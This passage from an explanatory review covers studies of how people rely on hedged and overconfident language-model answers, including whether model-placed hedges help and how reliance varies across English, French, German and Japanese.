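The researchers used the answer key to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. People accepted 34% of those moves, while people who saw the same moves described without hedges accepted 59%. With these hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board. No real system could place hedges this way, so the result shows only what perfectly placed hedges could achieve.

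For the more realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. These hedges fell on wrong moves 69% of the time, but hedges placed at random would have done almost as well, because 64% of all moves were wrong.

People still took these hedges seriously. Acceptance of correctly flagged errors fell from 57% to 41%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant. Acceptance of right moves that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers didn't test this drop separately. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance. Overall, adding these hedges to the description didn't help people tell right moves from wrong ones.

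The participants judged recordings, so they never found out whether a move was right. In a longer collaboration, they might have learned to ignore unreliable hedges.

### Reliance in different languages

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, using an epistemic marker in every answer. They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. The participants saw difficult geography questions in English and their other language, with only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

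The table shows the results for strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% sure", with error rates for GPT-4o.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a strengthener that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Times people relied on a strengthener | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| The two multiplied together | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last row the risk of overreliance and conclude that it is highest in Japanese. But this risk applies only to answers with a strengthener, and 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese were hedges. The calculation also combines error rates from one set of questions with reliance measured on another, and assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers.

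The extra hedges in Japanese may not protect readers much. The same people were more likely to rely on an answer in Japanese than in English, whatever kind of marker it had, even a hedge. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may treat them as ordinary politeness.

How much readers rely on a phrase is hard to predict from how confident it sounds. The bilingual participants relied on strengtheners more in Japanese, although Japanese speakers in the study by Terranova and colleagues had given such phrases relatively low confidence ratings. A developer who uses a table of ratings to match hedges to confidence could therefore get the meaning right and still misjudge how much readers will rely on them.
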